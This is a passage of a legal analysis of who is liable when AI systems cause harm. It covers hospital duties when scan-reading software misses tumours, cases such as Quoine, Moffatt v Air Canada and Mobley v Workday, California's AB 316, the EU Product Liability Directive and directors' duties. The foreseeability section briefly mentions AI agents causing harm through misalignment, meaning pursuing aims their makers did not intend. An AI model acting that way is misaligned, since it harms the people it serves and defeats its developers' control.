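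- Nobody was careless. The developer tested the system thoroughly, the hospital checked it on its own past scans, and other responsible hospitals used it in the same way. Nobody can explain why it missed this tumour.

| What happened | Human-fault reading | Competent-human reading | Guarantee reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer careless, plain tumour | Hospital liable | Hospital liable | Hospital liable |
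| Clinician careless, plain tumour | Hospital liable | Hospital liable | Hospital liable |
| Nobody careless, plain tumour | Not liable | Hospital liable | Hospital liable |
| Nobody careless, faint tumour | Not liable | Not liable | Hospital liable |

If the radiologist was careless, the choice of reading makes no difference. The hospital is vicariously liable for its employee, so the patient does not need the non-delegable duty. If the developer was careless, the patient can recover from the hospital on any reading, and the hospital can try to pass the cost on.

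The readings give different results when the software misses an obvious tumour and nobody was careless. On the human-fault reading, the patient has no claim. Under the old arrangement with the independent laboratory, the hospital would have been liable if a radiologist had missed the same tumour by not looking carefully.

The competent-human reading can excuse a hospital even when the developer was careless. Suppose the developer's carelessness caused the system to miss a faint tumour that a properly tested version would have caught, but that a competent radiologist would also have missed. The hospital is liable on the human-fault reading, but not if the only test is a comparison with a competent human. A court that adopted the competent-human reading would therefore do better to add it to the older human-fault rule than to replace that rule.

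### Which reading the Statement supports

The Taskforce clearly rejected the argument that a hospital avoids liability if it was careful itself. It was less clear about whose failing the patient has to prove, or whether she has to prove one at all.

In the Taskforce's example, the trust tries to blame the developer. The example fits the human-fault reading, since the defect may well have been the developer's fault. But the Taskforce holds the trust liable because it took on the job of diagnosis, and this reason applies equally well if the developer was careful. The trust promised a competent diagnosis, and whether the patient got one has little to do with whether a programmer in another company did a good job. The reasoning therefore best supports the competent-human reading.

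A non-delegable duty is not a guarantee against all harm from AI. Under Mishcon de Reya's broad summary, the holder of the duty is likely to be liable where AI causes harm that the holder was "duty bound to protect against". But a hospital's duty is to protect patients against careless treatment, and it has never had to find every hidden disease. The Taskforce's example also involves a defective tool, and a system that misses what any competent radiologist would also have missed is not obviously defective.

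Practitioners have not settled on one interpretation. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe a duty that depends on the negligence of the party doing the work, which suggests that liability requires human fault. Clyde & Co advise that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective, but they call the case of a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output "more difficult". The defendant will argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the companies that made or supplied the tool. Clyde & Co's two statements are compatible if the second concerns only the clinician's own negligence, but a trust's lawyers would try to extend the reasonable-reliance argument to the trust.

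They would have a respectable case. Every successful claim for breach of a non-delegable duty described so far involved a human who was careless or deliberately did wrong. A judge who wanted to go further could rely on the Taskforce's reasoning, but no decision would require her to.

The case in which nobody was careless may also be uncommon for now. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. A hospital that lets software close files nobody has checked could be criticised for the same failure, especially if a quick second look would have caught most of the six plain tumours. The patient could then sue the hospital for its own carelessness. That claim becomes harder to make as the systems improve, because a person who checks thousands of correct reports may add little. The Taskforce also suggests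 that a radiologist might be negligent for failing to use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost.

### Who pays in the end?

To claim a contribution from the developer, the hospital will usually have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it. In the Taskforce's view, the developer of a specialised scan-reading application may owe this duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors that would harm patients and that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of the general-purpose model underlying the application is much less likely to owe a duty, because it cannot easily foresee every use. A developer that has issued updates to address risks may be more exposed to liability, because it has taken some responsibility for those risks.

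In the example, a hospital that pays £900,000 because of the pacemaker problem, which the developer knew about and did not correct, has a good claim to recover all or most of it. But if it pays because the system inexplicably missed an obvious tumour, the developer was not negligent, so the hospital cannot recover from it in negligence. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act would solve the problem if the system were built into a scanner, but the Taskforce thinks the Act is unlikely to cover software supplied on its own. The hospital then bears the whole loss unless the purchase contract contains an indemnity. The competent-human reading thus shifts the loss caused by this gap in the law from the patient to the hospital, which can at least insure against it and negotiate.

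According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when working alone. That makes sense, because the deployer has fewer chances to step in. But A&O Shearman note that the Taskforce also accepted that, at high levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold providers liable unless tort law develops.

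If AI missed a problem, 34% of people would hold the individual clinician responsible, 24% the hospital or trust, and only 6% the company that developed the product, according to research cited in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*. But when software reads the scan and closes the file, there may be no clinician to hold responsible.

### What each reading would encourage

The readings also give hospitals different reasons to adopt AI. Suppose that before buying the system, the hospital had its own radiologists read the same 10,000 scans. They missed all 20 faint tumours, as any competent radiologist would, and 8 plain ones through lapses of attention. The hospital was vicariously liable for those 8. Suppose also that nobody was careless with the AI system, and that every patient with a good claim sues.

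| Who reads the scans, and the rule | Cancers missed | Damages per year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, under existing law | 28 | £7.2 million |
| AI system, human-fault reading | 10 | £0 |
| AI system, competent-human reading | 10 | £5.4 million |
| AI system, guarantee reading | 10 | £9 million |

The AI system is better for patients, since it misses 18 fewer cancers. On the guarantee reading, though, the hospital pays £1.8 million a year more in damages, because it becomes liable for missing faint tumours, which it did not have to pay for when its radiologists missed them. A hospital that cared only about its bill would keep the radiologists. The human-fault reading can instead reward a switch to a worse system. The hospital saves £7.2 million by automating, and would save just as much with a system that missed rather more plain tumours than its staff did, as long as nobody could call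 the purchase careless.

On the competent-human reading, the hospital pays less in damages when the system makes fewer plain mistakes than people do, and more when it makes more. That is a strong practical argument for this reading, but it means the hospital gains nothing from finding faint tumours. Herbosch, who analyses the incentives that AI liability creates, wants the law to reward continuing improvement, not just human-level performance. He also explains that under negligence rules, once the injurer has taken the required care, the victim bears the remaining harm and the injurer has no reason to do less of the activity. Strict liability works better where the victim can do nothing to prevent the accident, such as a patient who may not even know that software has read her scan.

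But the human standard can rise over time. If competent radiologists come to use AI routinely, they would no longer miss a tumour that the software would have found, and the hospital would start to answer for missing it. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, would slow that change. She argues that doctors should have a duty to adopt or rely on AI only when their institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information about it to use their own judgment, even if the AI gets better results on average.

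### Treating the AI system as an employee

Several scholars in the United States would do what the Taskforce ruled out and make organisations vicariously liable for their software. One of them, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, argued in an article for the Oxford Law Blogs (2020) that the law treats companies as acting through their employees because companies control what their employees do and benefit from it, and that both reasons apply equally to algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that an algorithm is "employed" by a company that has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it, and that the company should be liable for harm the algorithm causes just as if it were a human employee. He is concerned that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by automating, as the hospital does in the example when its damages fall from £7.2 million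 to nothing.

The test is not simple to apply to the hospital. The hospital decides which scans the system reads and can switch it off, but the developer controls its training and updates, and both profit. Diamantis himself came to think the problem was difficult. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he set out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and found that most available schemes failed them.

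Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, deals more directly with split control. She would apply *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability, to whoever is best able to influence the system by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. Early in a system's life that will often be the designer, and later, as its use spreads, more often the operator. If several parties share control, the victim could recover the full sum from any of them. The usual reasons for vicarious liability seem to her to fit AI especially well. Employers can insure, and liability gives them a reason to choose and train their workers carefully. The rule also protects victims when the wrongdoer cannot pay, which is always the case with an AI system because it has no money.

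Lior is less convincing on the limits of employers' liability. Employers do not answer for what American lawyers call a frolic, when an employee goes off on business of his own. Lior thinks AI systems have no frolics because they exist only to carry out the tasks their makers gave them, even when they do so in ways nobody wanted. Any harmful act would then count as in the course of employment. English courts ask whether the relationship and the wrong are sufficiently connected, and for an AI agent with wide access to other people's computers, the answer could go either way.

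Both proposals have a more basic problem. Vicarious liability requires a way to decide when the employee has done wrong, and calling the scan-reading system an employee does not show that it was negligent to miss a tumour. If the court must treat the system "just as if" it were human, as Diamantis suggests, the natural question is whether a competent human would have missed the tumour, which is the same test as the competent-human reading. A non-delegable duty has the advantage that the patient does not have to work out who controls the software, because the hospital owes her the duty once it has taken her into its care.

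In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School described AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and argued that the law should rely on objective standards of conduct, which do not depend on what the agent meant. Their argument matters most for rules that require intention or knowledge. Negligence requires neither, so an objective standard is easier to apply to a misread scan than to a fraud.

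Lior doubts that the ordinary negligence test suits AI yet. American judges sometimes express the test as a formula, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its severity (L). For AI, she says, there is no agreement on what the precautions are, or on how likely and how serious the harm is. She calls the calculation extremely difficult but not impossible, and expects courts to begin with strict rules and relax them as the technology becomes familiar. Her objection has less force against the competent-human reading of a hospital's duty, because the court would be comparing a report with an image, which radiologists can already do.

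Herbosch prefers to compare AI with products. He thinks most AI systems raise problems already familiar in tort law, and that uncertainty about causation, for example, resembles the uncertainty in medical cases about whether a treatment would have worked. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law holds a manufacturer liable however careful it was. The developer would then be responsible for some of the six plain tumours in the example, even though nobody had been negligent.

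English law could move the same way. The Law Commission is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act, including its treatment of software, and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026. If Parliament extended the Act to software, a patient could sue the developer without proving fault. She would still have to show that the system was defective, and the developer would have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A hospital that had paid compensation because its system missed an obvious tumour could also claim contribution from the developer, even if the developer had taken care.

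## How have courts ruled when an automated system caused the loss?

Courts have been deciding who pays for computer errors since at least the early 1970s. They have mostly applied the ordinary law of contract, negligence, agency and defective products, and have seldom mentioned non-delegable duties.

### Contracts that no human approved

Alfred Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted six months' premium to his local State Farm agent and told the agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. The office's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

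In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered whether State Farm had waived its right to refuse to cover the accident. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm said it had neither the intent nor the knowledge, because the policy's reinstatement resulted from the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer".

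The judges found that State Farm's staff had the necessary knowledge. Two claims employees knew about the accident by 6 October, the reinstatement notice went out on 10 October, and nobody told Bockhorst until 18 November that he was not covered. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," wrote Judge Murrah, and State Farm had to pay. The agent's omissions had caused the computer's mistake, so the court did not have to consider what would happen if a computer made one when the staff had done everything right.

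The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was harder, because nobody at the company that profited knew about the error until afterwards. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the market-making orders. In April 2017 Quoine's staff changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, which then lost access to outside prices. With few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two traders might not be able to repay their loans, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2's trading program sold it at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, so the two traders paid some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

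Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible, so Quoine relied on the law of mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one party made a fundamental mistake and the other knew of it, or in some circumstances should have known and took unfair advantage. But two programs had made these contracts, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

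The majority asked whether the person who wrote the program, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

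Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought it would have been obvious to any human that something had gone badly wrong, as it was to Boonen when he saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The Singapore Law Review's *algorithmic contracts* describes his approach as a test of what would be obvious to a reasonable person.

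The two opinions differ in much the same way as the readings of a hospital's duty. The majority looked for a fault in a real person's mind, as the human-fault reading does, while Mance asked what a sensible human in the computer's place would have noticed. The majority also limited their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what a programmer told them. A scan-reading system might meet the first condition, but it fails the second because it learned its rules from examples. Nobody chose its answer the way Boonen chose the fallback price, so there may be no programmer whose state of mind would help a court.

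### A chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the site that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused a refund.

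The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, Canada, ruled on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website.

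Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed its customer a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on that information. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

The weakest step is the finding of carelessness. The airline had given no information about what kind of chatbot it was or how it had been tested. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between two parts of the website. That inference is easy to make about an ordinary web page, which somebody wrote. An airline with good test records and a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in ten thousand would have a stronger defense. Steve Hedley, a scholar of private law, wrote in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email to other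 academics, that it was "a low-level decision" and that the analysis was rather superficial.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer without a trial. A radio host had sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented accusations against him in reply to a journalist's question. The journalist had recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and the judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) explains the result by saying that the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, and so remained the decision-maker.

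### Suing the company that supplied the system

Chang mainly discusses *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In Mobley v. Workday, Workday argued that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, refused to dismiss the case. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin found that the statutes do not distinguish between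 delegating this work to a person and delegating it to software. By contrast, she said, the seller of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent of an employer that used it to sort workers by birthdate and filter out those over forty.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and they do not require an applicant to prove that a programmer or a machine had a discriminatory purpose.

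A non-delegable duty holds a party responsible for work it hired someone else to do. Under Lin's ruling, the company that took over the work can also be liable if the allegations are true, and the employer remains responsible for its own hiring. This helps an applicant who has been rejected a hundred times by different employers and suspects that the rejections have the same cause.

Workday is hard to classify as an agent because an agent normally acts under the principal's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that the principal needs only a right of control, even if it never uses it. Employers have that right because they can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract. Chang would distinguish agents from suppliers by how much weight their output carries in the decision. A vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never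 override would be an agent, even if the recruiters are formally free to disagree, while the seller of a plain candidate database would be a supplier. The publisher of an open model that an employer runs itself would not be an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

Chang finds support in California's employment regulations of October 2025, which define an agent to include anyone who carries out a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated decision system. Chang describes the judge, the regulator and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same answer, but by Chang's own account the regulator finished its text after Lin's order and followed her wording closely, and the lawyers had an obvious reason to adopt it.

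Nobody has yet proved what the software did. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed older applicants to join a single nationwide age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading. In June Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she then refused Workday an early appeal on the age question.

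On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

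The other leading case against a supplier arose from a car crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

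The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued in product liability that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The claimants could not collect McGee's share from Tesla because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of compensation. The High Court of Australia refused in *Pafburn* to let a similar rule reduce the builder's liability for breaching its non-delegable duty.

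Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). They argue that Florida law sets this limit and that very large awards discourage useful innovation. Applying the limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million.

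A driver using Autopilot is supposed to watch the road, so the system is not autonomous AI in the sense used here. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, who had failed to watch the road. If a car had no driver, a jury would have to decide whether the manufacturer should bear that share too.

### How firm is the pattern?

The claimants in these cases did not need to rely on a non-delegable duty. Bockhorst and B2C2 had contracts, Moffatt was dealing with the airline's own website, Mobley could rely on a statute that names agents, and the families in Florida could sue over a defective product. A non-delegable duty would help most when the claimant is a patient or pupil in the defendant's care, and none of these claimants was.

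Only three of the five defendants were organisations that had deployed a system, and in each of those cases a person had made an identifiable mistake or the court was willing to infer one. The insurance agent left out the accident, Quoine's staff forgot to update a program, and Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". These cases therefore do not settle whether a hospital must pay when its software misses an obvious tumour even though everyone took care. *Walters*, in which the claimant could not prove negligence, suggests that a claimant relying on ordinary fault would lose.

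The legal authority is also limited. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, Lin has ruled only on allegations, and the verdict against Tesla was under appeal. The two appellate decisions, *Bockhorst* and *Quoine*, concern programs that followed fixed instructions. The Taskforce found that England has nothing comparable.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's legislature addressed Air Canada's argument directly. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers the whole supply chain, from developer to deployer, so no company in it can use that defence.

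AB 316 leaves the other defences in place. A defendant can still dispute causation, for example by showing that the patient's cancer would have been fatal even with prompt treatment. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was wholly or partly to blame, as Tesla did. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, which in negligence includes carelessness, so the statute does not make a careful hospital pay for its software's mistake.

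AB 316 may therefore change little in practice, since the argument failed in *Moffatt* without a statute. It probably matters most for causation, where a defendant might otherwise say that the system's own choice came between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Connecticut has a narrower rule for hiring. Employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

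### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, however the supplier delivers it. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products marketed from that date, and older products stay under the old law.

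Suppose the hospital in the scan example is in France and buys its system in 2027. The software misses a plain tumour, although the developer tested it thoroughly. The patient can claim against the developer but must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. On that test, software is probably defective if it misses a plain tumour but probably not if it misses a faint one. The directive could therefore give the patient much the same result as the competent-human reading, but against the developer.

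It also makes her case easier to prove. If her case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

A developer can usually escape liability by showing that the product was probably not defective when it was sold. This defence fails if the defect came from software updates within the developer's control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers will probably rely on this second defence often when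 nobody can explain a system's errors. It may not help them much, because testing can reveal that a system misses tumours even when nobody knows why.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that is not for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt, B2C2 or Mobley. It mainly imposes liability on manufacturers and the businesses that import or distribute their products. A hospital that only uses the software, without substantially modifying it, is not liable under the directive, so the patient's claim against the hospital still depends on national law.

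### Foreseeability

A defendant in California can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The two arguments rest on much the same evidence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how American courts should treat the foreseeability argument when an AI agent working with little or no oversight injures someone.

One of Abungu's examples is an agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The developer will describe the accident in detail, as a novel chain of inputs and decisions that no engineer could have predicted. The resident will describe it broadly, as a fire started by a system that controlled a stove, which makes the harm obviously foreseeable. Courts have no fixed rule for choosing between these descriptions, so different judges could reach opposite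 results on the same accident.

In American negligence law, foreseeability can affect whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it was careless, and whether its carelessness was a close enough cause of the harm. Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability when deciding causation. Herbosch likewise thinks it enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu considers the question of duty more urgent. Judges normally decide whether there was a duty, and a ruling that there was none ends the case before a jury considers what the developer did.

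Abungu proposes keeping the existing law where it already favours claimants. In states where judges decide the duty question by asking whether the particular accident was foreseeable, Abungu would have them use broad categories instead, and accept that agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). The detailed inquiry into foreseeability would remain at the later two points, so outlandish accidents would not lead to liability.

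The justification is that developers largely cause the unpredictability themselves. They make what Abungu calls "abstraction choices", such as preferring accuracy and efficiency to a design that people can understand and predict. A developer who gives up control for better performance should not benefit in court when the system behaves unexpectedly.

This explains why it may be fair for developers to bear the cost, but it does not make an accident any easier to foresee. Choosing an opaque system may also have been right for patients, since a simple scan-reading program whose every step a radiologist could check might miss many more tumours. The argument that the developer should pay anyway, because it chose the risk and profits from it, leads towards strict liability. Abungu keeps to negligence partly because it is available whether or not a court regards the AI system as a product.

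The defence is more useful for some tasks than others. An agent with open-ended access to someone's home or computer can cause harm in ways that are hard to list in advance, so how broadly the harm is described may decide the case. The scan reader has one task and a measurable error rate. It missed 6 of 180 plain tumours, and a trial on the hospital's past scans would have given some warning of this. Nobody could have predicted which patients' tumours it would miss, but English law does not require that. The hospital and the developer would do better to argue that they knew about the risk and took reasonable care to reduce it. AB 316 and Abungu's proposal both allow that argument.

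## When does a named individual answer for work that others did?

In almost every case so far, the party that had to pay was an organisation. An organisation's non-delegable duty does not pass to the people who run it. The hospital's chief executive did not take the patient into her own care, so the patient cannot sue her for breach of the hospital's duty. Holding an executive accountable as well requires a different rule.

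In a hypothetical case, a food company's chief executive approves an AI purchasing agent that chooses egg suppliers, places orders and accepts deliveries without an employee approving each purchase. The company's policy is to buy only from farms with a recent clean test for salmonella. The agent buys 200,000 cheap eggs from a farm whose test certificate has lapsed. Some are contaminated, the company sells them, and customers fall ill. The chief executive had never heard of the farm. The company has broken food-safety law, but whether she is personally liable depends on the country and the legal rule used against her.

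### When a director answers for the company's tort

The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of Hornby Street Ltd, which for about ten years sold clothes with polo players and the words "Santa Monica Polo Club" on them. Lifestyle owned the trade marks of the Beverly Hills Polo Club, and sued the siblings as well as the company. Trade mark infringement is a strict liability wrong, so Hornby Street was liable whether or not anyone there knew that shoppers might confuse the brands. The trial judge thought the siblings' knowledge made no difference either, and held them jointly liable. He ordered them to hand over a tenth of their salaries for the period as profits of the infringement. The company no longer existed by the time of the appeal.

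The siblings argued that a director who acts in good faith and with reasonable care cannot be liable, because the law treats the director's acts as the company's. Lord Leggatt, with whom the other judges agreed, rejected that argument. A director who commits a tort personally is liable for it like anyone else. But Hornby Street had made the sales, so the Ahmeds could be liable only as accessories, for procuring the company's wrong or joining in a common plan to commit it. Lord Leggatt held that an accessory must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer need not. The same knowledge is required of a person who induces a breach of contract. He thought it unjust to hold people liable for someone else's wrong when they acted in good faith without that knowledge. Nobody had found that the Ahmeds knew the essential facts, so they won.

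*The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, reads the decision as establishing a general principle of private law that accessory liability is never strict. That principle protects the food company's chief executive, who approved the agent but did not know that it was buying eggs from an untested farm. A customer could still try to prove that she personally owed him a duty of care and broke it, but this is difficult when she had so little to do with the purchase.

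### The duty to keep supervising

A director also owes duties to the company, including a duty to use reasonable care. The company, its liquidator or a regulator can enforce these duties, so they do little for a customer with food poisoning. But a director can breach them without knowing about the wrong, so they are stricter than the rule in *Lifestyle*.

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses, and the government asked the courts to disqualify several of its directors. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Baker (No 5)*, usually called *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker said in 1998 that directors must acquire and keep up enough knowledge of the business to do their job. They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise them. How much supervision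 is enough depends on the facts, including the director's role in managing the company. The judge also refused to let a director excuse incompetence in his actual job by showing that he could have managed an easier one.

Doing nothing at all is the clearest breach of a director's duties. When Lexi Holdings sued its directors, a judge declared that two of them had breached their duties through "their total inactivity", as the Court of Appeal later recounted. An article on the legal website Mondaq applies the *Barings* duty to AI. If an AI system's flawed analysis costs the company money, a director who failed to question or verify it could be in breach of section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires reasonable care, skill and diligence.

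The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) shows how close that attention must be when a director personally approves something. The directors of Centro, a property group, had approved 2007 accounts that classed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion given after the end of the financial year. Justice Middleton called the directors "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" and accepted that they could delegate the preparation of the accounts, but he found that all seven had broken their duty of care. A director must read and understand the financial statements, compare them with what he knows or should know about the company, and ask questions if something does not fit. The directors had known about the debts, or should have, and the judge thought that a careful reader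 would have easily spotted the errors.

Counsel had warned that such a standard would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. The judge doubted it, because directors are well paid and their position is prestigious. Lawyers have a similar duty to check the court filings they sign.

Under both decisions, a director can be liable for something she did not know but should have found out. Her defence is that she chose competent people, supervised them as her role required and had no reason for suspicion.

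### Rulings on directors and AI

Australian judges began to discuss AI and directors' duties in 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the company regulator, had sued former directors and executives of the casino group Star Entertainment over their handling of money laundering and criminal activity. In *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had broken their duty of care. He ordered Bekier to pay $700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He ordered Martin to pay $400,000 and banned her for seven years, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Both appealed in July.

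The judge cleared the seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the business. Directors may rely on what managers tell them unless they know, or should know, of facts that make this unsafe. A&O Shearman's *ASIC v Bekier* notes that the thin written record also helped the seven, because ASIC could not show what they had known or discussed beyond it. The firm calls this a precarious defence and advises directors to ask, "where would the records show that I thought about this risk carefully?"

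AI came up because the directors had complained about the volume of their papers, which ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. Justice Lee replied that a board can control the information it receives. He thought AI might help with the overload if its use was "controlled and transparent", but LSJ's *When duty calls* quotes him as saying that technology "cannot displace judgment".

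*The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Australian director's duty of care as "personal and non-delegable". The phrase means something different here than in *Woodland*, because a director breaks this duty only by being careless herself.

Another Australian provision comes closer to the tort rule. Under section 190 of the Corporations Act, a director is responsible for what a delegate does with the board's powers as if the directors had done it themselves. She has a defence if she believed on reasonable grounds, after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable, competent and would act as directors must. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, argues in the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that this scheme does not fit AI. The Act allows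 directors to delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI system is not a person. A director who delegates a board power directly to software therefore cannot rely on the scheme's protection.

Bell was less sure about a director who delegates to a manager who then uses AI. The manager may have to be competent at using AI as well as at the task, and a court might decide that the board had in substance delegated to the software. He suggested that boards require managers to disclose when they used AI and how they checked the results. The food company's board might answer that buying eggs is everyday business and not one of its own powers. Bell was mainly discussing directors' own use of AI, so his argument does not settle the point.

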